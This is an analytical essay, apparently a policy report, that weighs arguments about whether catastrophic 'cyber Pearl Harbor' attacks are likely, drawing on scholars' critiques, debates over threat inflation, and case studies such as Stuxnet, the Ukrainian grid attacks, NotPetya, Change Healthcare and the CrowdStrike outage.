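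War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a review of Rid's book, makes a related criticism with the example of code that disables the catapults on an aircraft carrier. The code destroys nothing and injures nobody, yet a ship worth $15 billion can no longer launch its planes. In a passage from the journal International Security quoted in *Correspondence*, the international relations scholar Lucas Kello argues that a framework taken from Clausewitz misses the main danger, which he sees in the growing range of harms between war and peace.

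The definition still matters for deciding who should respond. If most attacks are crime or sabotage, police, regulators and the companies that own the equipment have a larger role than the armed forces, and talk of war may lead a government to assign the response to the wrong people. Someone who thought a cyberattack could kill 100,000 people could fully accept this argument, because it is about policy.

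### What an attacker would gain

Erik Gartzke argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that if cyberattacks could achieve what war does, it would hardly matter whether they counted as war. He criticizes those who warn of catastrophe for showing that an attack could happen without addressing whether anyone capable of it has a reason to carry it out. Most of the violence that could happen never does. Drivers waiting at a crossing could kill the pedestrians in front of them, and the United States could probably conquer Canada, but they don't because they would gain nothing by it.

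According to Gartzke, force can serve a political purpose in two ways. A state can use it to take something, such as territory, or to hurt or threaten an enemy until the enemy gives in. He thinks cyberattacks are poorly suited to both.

Conquest requires lasting damage, and victims can quickly repair most of what a cyberattack does. A blackout may be very expensive, but once power returns, the losses stop and the victim's armed forces are as strong as before. The attacker therefore has to use the hours or days of confusion for something else, usually a conventional attack.

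Gartzke uses Pearl Harbor itself to illustrate this. Japan wanted to hold off the American fleet long enough to seize oil fields in South-East Asia and fortify what it had taken. He imagines Japanese planes carrying "delay bombs" that only disabled ships for hours, days or perhaps weeks. Japan would soon have faced an angry enemy whose fleet was intact. The raid would have been worth making only if Japan could then have invaded the American mainland, which it had no serious plans to do. Gartzke concludes that there will be no cyber Pearl Harbor, except possibly from a country that has decided it can take on America's conventional forces.

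Threats have a different problem because they have to be believable. In the 1990s the United States could reveal that it had stealth aircraft without making them much less useful, because other countries were slow to develop countermeasures. But a state that proves it can switch off another country's phone network also shows the victim what to fix. Gartzke calls these "use and lose" capabilities. A state that offers no proof may seem to be bluffing. Anonymity, which the warnings usually treat as an advantage for the attacker, makes it even harder to threaten a country, since the country can't surrender to an unknown enemy.

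For these reasons, Gartzke expects cyberattacks to mostly help states that are already strong, as when Russia combined them with its invasion of Georgia in 2008. *Making Sense of Cyberwar*, the Belfer Center's summary of his article, says, "Cyberwar benefits the strong." RAND's players in the 1990s had worried that cheap hacking would instead let weak enemies hurt a superpower.

One problem with Gartzke's argument is that some damage is permanent or slow to repair. An attack can kill people, and a large generator can take many months to replace. Gartzke could reply that even lasting damage won't benefit the attacker if it only enrages the victim. But his argument would then be about whether an attack would achieve its political aims, and it would be consistent with a catastrophic blackout that killed thousands of people and achieved none of them.

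Governments also make mistakes, such as Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which Gartzke calls a "prodigious failure" in grand strategy. The futility of an attack makes it less likely only if the attacker recognizes that it would be futile.

Gartzke's argument is least reassuring about states that are at war or expect to be. His main condition is that force has to follow the disruption, and in a war over Taiwan it would. Gartzke stresses that no foreign army could subdue the United States, but China might only need to delay American forces, and a temporary disruption can do that. His reasoning seems to predict an attack on ports, railways and military communications in that situation. It gives much less reason to expect an attack on a city's water supply, which would delay hardly anyone, unless the aim was to frighten the public.

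Gartzke argues that terrorists depend on fear, and that people whose power goes out or whose bank account is frozen feel anger, frustration or resignation instead. A group that wants terror, he concludes, will do better with bombs. This is plausible for a short outage but less so for a chemical release. He also assumes that terrorists hurt people in order to change what a government does. But Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, expected the end of the world and wanted to hasten it. Gartzke half concedes the point when he writes, in a footnote about vampires and zombies, that aggression becomes endemic if harm is its own reward. If such a group has not attacked a power grid, it probably lacks the skill. Peter Singer, a writer on military technology, argued in a 2012 article that targeted attacks need expertise terrorists don't have, according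 to *The Cyberskeptics*, a Cato Institute reading list of sceptical work.

The theory fits criminals badly because they don't care about the balance of power. Temporary damage is enough for them, since victims will pay to end it sooner. Ransomware, which encrypts files until the victim buys the key, also avoids the problem of making threats believable, because the gang attacks before it makes its demand. The victim doesn't need to know who the gang is, only where to send the money. Gangs do have a reason to avoid a catastrophe, because they want victims who can pay and governments that don't make hunting them a priority. But they could still cause one by accident, because they can misjudge what depends on the computers they lock.

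### How hard a destructive attack is

The operational argument doesn't depend on what attackers want. Jon Lindsay, another political scientist, made an early version of it in his 2013 article "Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare". According to the Cato Institute list, he used Stuxnet to challenge the beliefs that the internet favours militarily weak attackers, that attack is getting easier while defence gets harder, and that deterrence works poorly in cyberspace.

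Stuxnet is a good case here because it did break machines. Its makers had to get malware into a guarded plant with no internet connection, and they reportedly practised on centrifuges of the same type. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) cites forensic evidence that development took five years. Very few governments could have done this, and the two that did had some of the best intelligence services in the world.

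A destructive attack could take less work than Stuxnet did, though. Much of the effort probably went into secrecy, because the attackers wanted the centrifuges to keep failing for reasons the Iranians couldn't work out. An attacker who wanted to wreck a plant once, and didn't mind everyone knowing it was sabotage, could skip some of that work. But Stuxnet targeted a single facility, and most cyber-doom scenarios need dozens to fail together.

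In July 2002, the US Naval War College and Gartner, a technology research firm, held an exercise in which specialists planned a "Digital Pearl Harbor" against the electricity grid, telephone networks, the internet and the financial system. They concluded that the attack would take $200 million, a country's intelligence resources and five years of preparation, but thought a smaller group could do serious local damage.

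As in the RAND game, nobody carried out the attacks, so the figures are informed guesses. Such guesses can differ widely. Lloyd's priced its blackout at only several million dollars, partly because the attackers in its scenario targeted only one industry.

The higher figure, $200 million, would have been far beyond most terrorist groups, since the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost al-Qaida around half a million dollars. For a large state, though, it is roughly the price of two fighter jets, and five years is not a long time to prepare for a war. The exercise therefore supports the sceptics' views on terrorists but gives little support to their views on China or Russia.

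### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer, a researcher at ETH Zürich, tried to explain why cyberattacks often disappoint the people who launch them. He compares hackers to undercover agents. An agent joins an institution and secretly turns it against its owners, and a hacker does much the same with a computer system. Maschmeyer calls both subversion, a broader use of the word than Rid's. Either operation usually ends when the victim discovers it, because the victim can arrest the agent or delete the malware. An attacker therefore has to find a weakness, exploit it, gain access and keep it, all without being noticed.

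According to Maschmeyer, this forces attackers to trade off three things:

- Speed is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
- Intensity combines how badly the attack affects each target, which he calls scope, with how many targets it affects, which he calls scale.
- Control is how far the attacker commands the target system and the effects produced through it.

Maschmeyer thinks an attacker can maximise at most two of speed, intensity and control. If everything else stays equal, a gain in one tends to reduce the others, though he doesn't claim this is a strict law. Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make mistakes and lose control. If they want more intensity, they have to break into more systems, or more sensitive ones, which gives the victims more chances to notice. More control takes longer and usually means attacking fewer targets.

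The December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies shows how this works. Maschmeyer, like Western governments, attributes it to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russia's military intelligence service. In May 2014, Sandworm used a hijacked server at a Portuguese university to email the companies' employees. Although the emails were about Ukraine's railways, somebody opened the attachment, and the group got into the office networks.

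The hackers needed about five more months to find a way into the systems that operators use to watch and control the grid. They still couldn't cause a blackout, because they didn't know how to run the equipment, and learning took another 14 months. On the afternoon of 23 December 2015 they entered the commands by hand and disconnected about 30 substations. They also flooded the companies' phone lines with calls, and an hour and a half later they tried to erase the companies' computers to slow down the repairs. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours.

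In Maschmeyer's terms, Sandworm traded speed for high intensity, taking 19 months over the operation, and still had too little control to stop someone from using a manual switch. It was also lucky, because all the companies had discovered the intrusion months before the blackout and none had acted on it.

Sandworm then spent another year on a more ambitious attack, this time on the grid in Kyiv. Its new malware could in theory cause lasting damage by disabling protective relays. But the hackers had missed that the target's control systems reversed the order of network addresses, so part of the attack sent its commands to the wrong place. Operators restored power in 75 minutes. By contrast, Sandworm took only six months to prepare NotPetya, which it released in 2017. The malware spread automatically to an enormous number of computers, and Sandworm lost control of it, so it hit Russian companies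 as well.

This evidence fits the trilemma, but there isn't much of it. Maschmeyer studied five operations in one conflict, four of them by the same group. Some of his ratings are also debatable. He rates the 2015 blackout as high in scale, although it affected less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's population. If its scale were rated low, the operation would count as slow, small and poorly controlled. That would make cyberattacks look even less effective, but it wouldn't show a trade-off. The Kyiv attack may not show a trade-off either, since the mix-up over addresses may only mean that the hackers didn't test their code properly.

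A larger problem is that Maschmeyer asks whether cyberattacks help states achieve their goals, and control matters more to that question than to whether cyberattacks could cause a catastrophe. By his standard NotPetya was a poor result, because it brought sanctions on Russia and did not change Ukraine's course towards the European Union. But the loss of control made the damage worse. An attacker who doesn't care whom the malware hits, or who cares but miscalculates, can have both speed and scale.

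The best case against the theory is Jason Healey's *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022). Healey, who has worked on cyber policy in the White House, agrees that the trade-offs are real but doubts that they are special to cyber operations. Commanders in the Eighth Air Force also had to balance speed, intensity and control when they planned bombing raids over Germany, including those on Schweinfurt, and they still did terrible damage. An attacker who wants more intensity has to give up some speed or control, but the trade-off doesn't set a maximum intensity.

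Healey also thinks researchers focus too much on attacks on single targets. In what he calls a one-to-multitude attack, a single break-in gives access to thousands of organisations because they all use the same product, so the attacker largely avoids the work of studying each victim. When Russian spies got into the software company SolarWinds, they gained access to 18,000 organisations and exploited more than a hundred of them. Healey wrote in 2013 that attacks so far had been either widespread but brief or long-lasting but narrow, and one-to-multitude attacks mostly belong to the first group. They would become much more dangerous if the shared product were an industrial controller, and Healey expects the spread of insecure internet-connected devices to put more heavy machinery within attackers' reach.

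Like those who warn of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", Healey points to the restraint that states have shown so far, and he thinks a government that feared for its survival might abandon it. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, counters that cyberattacks become less effective, and so less attractive, as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. A military that needs to cut power on a particular day can't rely on an operation that may take 19 months and then fail.

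This is a good answer for a crisis that nobody saw coming. It works less well against a state that has pre-positioned itself, because most of the slow work is done before the war begins, although the victim may have discovered the intruders or replaced the equipment by then. Maschmeyer himself names two situations in which cyber operations are most likely to be worthwhile. One is a long, low-stakes rivalry between a strong state and a weak one. The other is competition between nuclear powers that expect to fight eventually, and his main example is the United States and China. He is therefore closer to American officials on the case that worries them most than the title of his article, "Why Cyber Operations Fall Short of Expectations", suggests.

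### The practical limits

The strategic and operational arguments rely on five practical limits, which restrain some attackers much more than others:

1. Skilled labour. Breaking physical equipment takes hackers and engineers who can work together for months or years. Large states employ such people, and most terrorist groups probably couldn't recruit them. An attacker who only wants to erase office computers needs far fewer.
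2. Knowledge of the target. Sandworm spent 14 months learning to operate Ukrainian grid equipment, and much of what an attacker learns at one plant is useless at the next. The limit is weaker where many organisations run the same software.
3. Control of effects. Malware that spreads by itself may hit the attacker's own country or its allies, and it may provoke a response the attacker didn't want. This only restrains people who would mind.
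4. Motive. A state has much more reason to attack during a war than in peacetime, while a criminal gang can profit from a disruption at any time.
5. Repair. Ukrainian operators could restore power in hours because they still had manual switches and staff who knew how to use them. Repair takes longer when equipment is broken rather than switched off, and longer again when many places need the same crews and spare parts at once.

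## The case that catastrophe talk distorts policy

Some critics focus less on what hackers can do than on how thirty years of warnings have shaped policy. They accuse officials, companies and journalists of threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. People can inflate a real threat, so someone could accept everything the American agencies say about Volt Typhoon and still agree with these critics.

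### Claims that nobody could check

*Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) compared the warnings with the case for invading Iraq. In September 2002 The New York Times, citing anonymous officials, reported that Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the article on television the same day as if it were independent confirmation. Experts at the Department of Energy had concluded that the tubes were unsuitable for enrichment and were probably meant for artillery rockets.

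Brito and Watkins saw the same thing happen with the power grid. In April 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese and Russian hackers had got into the American grid and left behind software that could disrupt it. The article again cited anonymous officials, and readers had no way to check the claim. Representative Yvette Clarke quoted the article at a hearing, and Senator Susan Collins relied on it when she introduced a cybersecurity bill.

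They could check some other claims. In *Cyber War*, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake suggested that the Slammer worm had contributed to the blackout of August 2003 and that criminal hackers had caused a blackout in Brazil in 2007. An American-Canadian task force had already ruled out malicious software as a cause of the 2003 blackout, and three Brazilian investigations had blamed soot and dust on high-voltage insulators for the one in 2007.

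Officials also liked to cite how often outsiders probed government computers. One commission put it at hundreds of thousands of times a day for the Defense Department, and a department official said 360 million. A probe is an automated check for a way in, like trying a doorknob, and amateurs do it too. The computer security specialist Jeremy Epstein replied in Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* that if your doorknob rattles thousands of times a day, you live in a bad neighbourhood. That is fair, but the probes are evidence that many people want to break in, not that they could cause the loss of electricity the commission went on to warn about.

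Panetta's 2012 speech is a smaller example. Defence officials told reporters that it would include newly declassified information about Shamoon. Brookings' *Pentagon Chief Reveals ‘Classified’ Cyber Threats … That You Read in August* points out that security researchers and the companies it hit had described the attack two months earlier. Panetta also called the scale and speed of the attacks on bank websites unprecedented. An executive at Prolexic, which sells protection against such attacks, said the firm had seen attacks that big before.

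Prominent people did make false or exaggerated claims, and others repeated them, but this tells us much less about the claims that nobody could check. In their 2024 advisory on Volt Typhoon, American agencies made a claim similar to the 2009 newspaper story that Chinese hackers were inside American infrastructure. This suggests that a claim can be roughly true even when nobody can check it, though the advisory doesn't prove that the newspaper was right about software planted in the grid.

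Brito and Watkins wanted the government to declassify more about cyber threats. They thought Stuxnet was the right kind of evidence because researchers could examine its code. Clarke, Knake and the former NSA director Michael Hayden also thought the government kept too much secret. Epstein agreed, but he compared demanding hard numbers before acting to demanding an accurate count of foreign spies before paying for the CIA. He preferred to rely on experts to judge the risk. But Americans also relied on people with secret evidence in 2002, when officials wrongly claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

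### Who gains from a bigger threat

Brito and Watkins suspect that money explains much of the inflation of cyber threats, and they cite a Cold War precedent. Around 1960 the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had between 500 and 1,000 long-range missiles, while the CIA estimated 50. The higher estimate gave the Air Force a good argument for receiving money that would otherwise go to the Army and Navy. The CIA's estimate was much closer, since the Soviets still had fewer than 100 during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

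By 2011 cybersecurity had also become a big business. Forecasters expected the federal government to spend $10.5 billion a year on information security by 2015, and Lockheed Martin, Boeing and other arms makers had set up cyber divisions. Mike McConnell, who told the public that America was losing a cyberwar, was a vice president at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. Politicians also wanted a share of the money. Communities in 18 states competed to host the headquarters of a new military cyber command, and Bossier City in Louisiana built an $11 million bomb-resistant "cyber fortress" with a moat.

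This evidence shows who stood to gain from exaggerating the threat, but not that anyone exaggerated it for that reason. Brito and Watkins say only that those who inflate the threat "might well benefit". The missile gap is a stronger case because we can compare the Air Force's estimate with the CIA's and with the actual number of Soviet missiles. Brito and Watkins had no less alarming secret estimate to compare with McConnell's. Epstein reluctantly agreed that contractors had flocked to the field for its budgets, but he pointed out that researchers had been discussing the problem long before the contractors arrived, and that people can make money from a real problem.

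The critics have leanings too, which are a reason to check their claims. The Mercatus Center, which published the first version of Brito and Watkins' paper and of Lawson's, generally favours light regulation. This shows in how Brito and Watkins decide whether the government should step in. They ask whether companies already have enough reason to protect themselves, and answer that a firm bears the loss when spies steal its designs. But they apply this test only to espionage and denial-of-service attacks, after setting aside attacks on infrastructure for lack of evidence. Regulation is easiest to justify for those infrastructure attacks, because most of the harm from a long blackout falls on a power company's customers.

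### An older fear

In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson assumes for the sake of argument that hackers could knock out critical infrastructure on a large scale, and asks whether economic or social collapse would follow. His argument therefore doesn't depend on how hard such an attack would be to carry out.

He traces the fear of collapse to a general unease about technology that people depend on but can't control. In the early 20th century, some Americans worried that "wire devils" would use the telegraph to crash the economy. In 1925 the British military strategist B. H. Liddell Hart argued that a modern state was so complex and interdependent that a sudden attack from the air could overwhelm it. New York had several blackouts in the 1930s without much trouble, but airpower theorists said a deliberate attack would be different.

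The Second World War tested their theory. Bombing made civilians angry and more determined, and Britain, Germany and Italy all increased their electricity generation.

An old fear can still be justified, so the example of the wire devils proves little. The bombing is better evidence, because its strategists shared a premise with many cyber-doom scenarios, that interdependence makes a society fragile, and the collapse they predicted did not happen. But bombing still killed hundreds of thousands of civilians, so anyone who dismissed the warnings as overblown in 1938 would have badly underestimated the danger, even though they were right that morale would hold.

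### How people behave when the power fails

After the war, the American military feared that civilians would panic under atomic attack, so it paid for research into how people behave in disasters. The researchers defined panic fairly strictly, as fear that overwhelms people's judgement, breaks the bonds between them and leads them to make things worse. They found it was rare. Survivors usually start helping each other before any official arrives, and looting is unusual.

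According to the accounts Lawson cites, this was true even in Hiroshima. Survivors began search and rescue within minutes. Within a day, some areas had electricity again, and the staff of 12 banks had gathered in one branch and started making payments. On 11 September 2001, nearly half a million people left Lower Manhattan in an evacuation that volunteers largely organised. In August 2003, a blackout of up to two days affected 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and New Yorkers volunteered to direct traffic. The blackout cost between $4 billion and $10 billion, and the highest death count Lawson mentions is 11. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, there was some looting in New Orleans, but sociologists found that helpful behaviour far outweighed it.

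Lawson's paper leaves out the New York blackout of July 1977, when looters hit more than 1,600 shops and the police arrested over 3,000 people. The city was close to bankruptcy and many people were out of work. This fits Lawson's view that poor communities with weak social ties cope badly, but it also means that nobody can count on people behaving as well as they did in the 2003 blackout.

None of his cases closely resembles a blackout lasting several weeks across many states. The 2003 blackout ended before most shops could run out of food or hospitals could run out of generator fuel. Hiroshima and New Orleans could get help from places that still had electricity. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, concludes from hurricanes and past blackouts that a cyberattack is highly unlikely to cut off power to tens of millions of people, and that civil unrest would be very unlikely even if one did.

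Hurricanes are a better comparison, since their outages can last for weeks or months. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, some people waited almost a year for power. Society on the island did not collapse, but the official estimate of deaths is 2,975. The storm also wrecked homes and roads, so we can't blame all of those deaths on the loss of electricity. Still, a disaster can kill thousands of people, the scale OpenAI uses for its thresholds, even when nearly everyone behaves well. Lawson has good evidence against stories of looting mobs and social collapse, but it doesn't show how many people would die in a long blackout.

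### What the warnings may have cost

Lawson thinks that talk of war leads governments to choose military solutions. When he wrote in 2011, the most significant American response had been to create Cyber Command. In one example he gives of military action going wrong, American forces took down a jihadist web forum, apparently damaging bystanders' computers and undermining an American intelligence operation. He also criticises Senator Joseph Lieberman's proposal to let the president cut the American internet off from the rest of the world during a major attack. He compares it to the wartime blackouts that cities imposed on themselves, which mostly failed to fool the bombers.

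Brito and Watkins worry more about privacy. McConnell had proposed re-engineering the internet so that officials could trace who did what, and Clarke and Knake wanted the largest internet providers to inspect traffic for malicious code. Both measures would also make it easier to watch ordinary users.

These were mostly proposals, though, and Congress never gave the president Lieberman's "kill switch". Panetta used the language of war, but he asked Congress for security standards at power and water companies. So the link between language and policy looks weaker than Lawson suggests. His most serious example is from before the Second World War. According to the historian Tami Davis Biddle, an exaggerated fear of German bombers strongly influenced Britain's decision not to stop Hitler sooner.

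The idea that catastrophe talk makes people fatalistic has less support. Lawson and his colleagues studied Twitter reactions to *American Blackout*, a 2013 television drama about a cyberattack on the grid, and Greco's *Does Fear Work?* includes their study in its discussion of how fear can backfire. Research on frightening messages in general suggests otherwise. Wilson, Albarracín and colleagues pooled 127 articles covering 27,372 people, and Albarracín told PsyPost (2015) that they could identify no circumstances in which such messages backfire. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, write that earlier reviews found a moderately positive effect on average, but that researchers don't fully understand how much it helps to tell people what they can do.

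Unlike a smoker, who can quit, a television viewer can't protect the power grid. *Cyber security fear appeals*, by Renaud and Dupuis, reviewed the wider research for use in cybersecurity and found disagreement about whether frightening people helps at all. Catastrophe talk may make people fatalistic, but nobody has shown that this does much harm.

Critics also say dramatic warnings distract from ordinary security. In November 2024, British newspapers reported that Pat McFadden, a cabinet minister, would warn that Vladimir Putin was ready to cripple Britain with cyberattacks. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) responded that such language draws attention away from ransomware and espionage, and helps Russia by making it look stronger. Basic protections such as network security and staff training were still uneven across the country. Lee (2026), in *Secure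 What Is Already Here*, made a similar complaint after senators heard a briefing on the danger AI poses to humanity that nobody from cybersecurity attended.

Chatham House gives no figures showing that the warnings pulled money or attention away from the basics. The basics often help protect against catastrophic attacks too. A power company that fixes known flaws and separates its office network from its control systems is harder for both extortionists and the Chinese military to attack. The distraction argument is stronger where the threats need different defences. Lawson and Middleton note that many people now think the fixation on a cyber Pearl Harbor left the United States focused on the wrong threat when Russia interfered in the 2016 election.

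### Clapper's forecast of 2015

American intelligence agencies had moved away from the idea of a cyber Pearl Harbor before that election. In September 2015 James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, told a House committee in a written statement that the likelihood of a catastrophic attack from any particular actor was "remote at this time" (Clapper, 2015, *Worldwide Cyber Threats*). He expected a steady series of low-to-moderate attacks whose damage would add up, rather than a "Cyber Armageddon" that disabled all American infrastructure. His examples included the theft of 21.5 million people's records from the government's personnel office and a breach that cost the retailer Home Depot an estimated $62 million.

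The agencies' annual threat assessment had used the same language earlier that year, and Just Security read it as an effort to change the debate. Clapper's view deserves a lot of weight because he had access to classified evidence that Brito and Watkins did not. He also led agencies that might have gained from a more alarming account, so his statement counts against the idea that officials always inflate the threat.

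Clapper still took the threat seriously. CBS News reported that the agencies continued to list cyberattacks as the top danger to national security, ahead of terrorism. Clapper wrote that foreign actors were developing access to American infrastructure, which they might quickly use to cause disruption if their intentions became hostile. When he called "Armageddon" remote, he was not describing a blackout across several states, which would be far less severe. Small risks from individual attackers can also add up. If ten groups each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is nearly 10 per cent.

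His statement listed propaganda among the planned tasks of Russia's new cyber command but didn't mention elections. He had explicitly rejected the Armageddon picture, yet he didn't warn of the 2016 operation either, so it's doubtful that doom talk was why people missed it.

### The AI companies' exercises

*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) replies to Curi's report, published five days earlier, that AI executives were planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe. Lawson argues that the companies are repeating an old script in which disaster is inevitable, the public will panic, and only the aftermath, or fear of it, will make Washington act. Journalists, he says, then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat. He traces the "day after" label back past RAND's exercises to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. He thinks exercises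 like RAND's can serve as sophisticated marketing, and that the AI companies' intended audience is Congress. He adds that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses in the real war with Iran, unlike in RAND's scenario.

Lawson is right that an exercise is not evidence that the disaster it simulates will happen, but his account of the companies' motives is less convincing. The contractors of 2010 warned about other people's weapons and sold protection against them. The AI companies are warning about a danger that their own products may increase, which invites restrictions on those products. They may still benefit, because they also sell defensive tools and would probably rather help write the rules before a disaster than have angry legislators write them afterwards.

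The disaster research also supports his argument less here than it did in 2011, because the executives in Curi's report were preparing for a political backlash rather than panic. People can behave sensibly in a disaster and then support drastic policies afterwards. New Yorkers evacuated calmly on 11 September 2001, and eighteen months later the United States invaded Iraq. The companies therefore have good reason to expect political upheaval after a serious attack.

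### Useful warnings

A warning can also prevent the disaster it describes, and then seem mistaken because nothing happened. According to The CyberWire's *Bye bye, cyber Pearl Harbor* (2021), a cyber Pearl Harbor could have happened in the 1990s, when the phrase was new and engineers designed industrial control systems without much thought for security. If better defences have since made such an attack harder, the people who gave the warnings may deserve some credit.

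The clearest examples of warnings that led to action were demonstrations. Eligible Receiver helped bring about a joint command for defending military networks, and the Aurora test gave utilities a specific weakness to fix. Real attacks can also increase security spending. Clapper reported that after the attacks on bank websites in 2012 and 2013, JPMorgan planned to spend $250 million a year on security, and that after hackers broke into the bank in 2014, its chief executive expected to double the budget. It is harder to find defences that resulted from speeches about Pearl Harbor. Those who say that infrastructure is still badly protected also can't claim that its defences did much to prevent a catastrophe.

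Governments and companies need scenarios because they can't rehearse a response to something they haven't described. Lawson accepts this, citing Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. Cyber Command sponsored a collection of Naval Postgraduate School essays that used Pearl Harbor and other cases to study surprise attacks. Scenarios do harm when people treat them as forecasts. Lloyd's made that mistake less likely by publishing its assumptions about generators, repair times and public confidence, whereas Panetta gave his audience nothing comparable to check. With those assumptions, a sceptic can reject the trillion-dollar version of the Lloyd's blackout and still learn something from the smaller ones.

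## What cyberattacks have done so far

Hackers have broken machines, cut off electricity, closed car factories and delayed blood tests, but nobody has carried out an attack on the scale the warnings describe. Governments, companies and researchers have published estimates of the damage, some of them little better than guesses.

### Broken machines and blackouts

Stuxnet is still the best-documented case of a program destroying equipment. It reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on USB sticks or contractors' laptops, and made centrifuges spin at speeds that broke some of them. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that follows nuclear programmes, estimated in 2010 that Iran had lost about 1,000 of nearly 9,000 centrifuges, based on how many it removed. Centrifuges of this type often failed anyway, so Stuxnet may have destroyed fewer. Iran installed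 replacements within months. *Cyber Operations in the Israel–US Conflict with Iran*, from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, describes how Iran has since built up hackers of its own who can carry out large destructive attacks.

The attack on Ukrainian power companies in December 2015 cut off about 225,000 customers, according to the US government. Power soon returned, but the hackers had also overwritten the software on devices that let operators control substations remotely. More than two months later, staff still had to operate some of the equipment by hand. An attack on Kyiv a year later interrupted roughly a fifth of the city's electricity. Investigators reported no deaths from either blackout.

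The most alarming case caused no physical damage. Many industrial plants have a safety system, a separate set of controllers that shuts the plant down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. In 2017 hackers at a Saudi petrochemical plant installed malware, later named Triton, that could reprogram those controllers. An attacker who disabled the safety system and tampered with the ordinary controls might have caused an explosion or released toxic gas. But the hackers made a mistake, and the safety controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant in June and again in August. The second shutdown led investigators to the malware. American prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian state research institute.

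Triton is good evidence that a capable attacker was willing to risk killing people, since there are few other reasons to interfere with a safety system. The hackers may, however, only have wanted the option of causing an accident later. Triton is also evidence that such attacks are hard, because the hackers had reportedly been in the company's networks for years and still got it wrong. None of these operations reached beyond a single plant or a few power companies.

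### Losses that spread through shared systems

The most expensive attacks have mostly hit computers that hold data. WannaCry, which the American and British governments blame on North Korea, spread in May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. The ransomware used an exploit stolen from the NSA and hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the spread the day it began by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran.

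Hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) were among the victims of WannaCry. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, compared hospital records from the week of the attack with a baseline. They found no significant change in activity across the whole health service, but infected hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients a day. The researchers valued the lost activity at £5.9 million.

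The better-known figure of £92 million comes from the British government. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, a review for heart surgery staff, describes it as revenue lost over four days, along with almost 20,000 cancelled appointments. In the government's breakdown, however, most of the £92 million was for computer repairs and upgrades after the attack. Both estimates may be reasonable, but anyone who quotes the larger one as the value of lost care overstates that value several times over.

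NotPetya followed six weeks later. Sandworm, which had also caused the blackouts, hid it in an update to an accounting program that most companies doing business in Ukraine used. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no working way to recover their files. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, which took about ten days. It managed this partly because a power cut had disconnected a server in its Ghana office that held the only surviving copy of data it needed to rebuild its network.

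The White House estimated that the NotPetya malware did $10 billion in damage worldwide, and Tom Bossert, then President Trump's homeland security adviser, said that nobody had died. The government has not published its calculation. Six of the largest corporate victims, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, reported losses that add up to about $2.3 billion, so more than three quarters of the total is an estimate of everyone else's losses. The order of magnitude is plausible, since the malware hit many companies that never reported a loss, but $5 billion would be about as easy to defend.

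An attack on one company can disrupt many others that depend on it, even if the attack doesn't spread by itself. Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. In February 2024, a criminal gang called BlackCat got in with a stolen password, through a remote-access page that didn't require a second proof of identity. The company's owner, UnitedHealth, disconnected the systems and paid a $22 million ransom. The hackers had stolen data on about 190 million people. Most pharmacy claims were going through again in about two weeks, but full recovery took about nine months. UnitedHealth put its own costs from the attack at $3.1 billion for the year. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74 per cent of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to approve treatment.

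The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 shows how much harm an intrusion into office systems can do to a factory. A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility. The company shut down its systems at the start of September and made no cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers and dealers. The company reported £196 million in direct costs for the quarter. Most of the difference between the two figures comes from lost production, which is harder to measure because a factory can make up some of it later.

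The CrowdStrike outage was an accident. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, it sent customers an update that made the program look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20. The program tried to read past the end of that data, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time, but most were working again within about ten days. Parametrix, a firm that analyses risks for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

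This is a useful test of correlated failure because nobody had to overcome any defences. The update reached less than 1 per cent of Windows computers and left their data intact. A hostile update through the same channel could have erased the data, and recovery would have been more like Maersk's than like a restart. But an attacker would first have to take control of the channel without the company noticing. The makers of NotPetya did that at a small Ukrainian software firm, which was presumably much easier than at a large security company.

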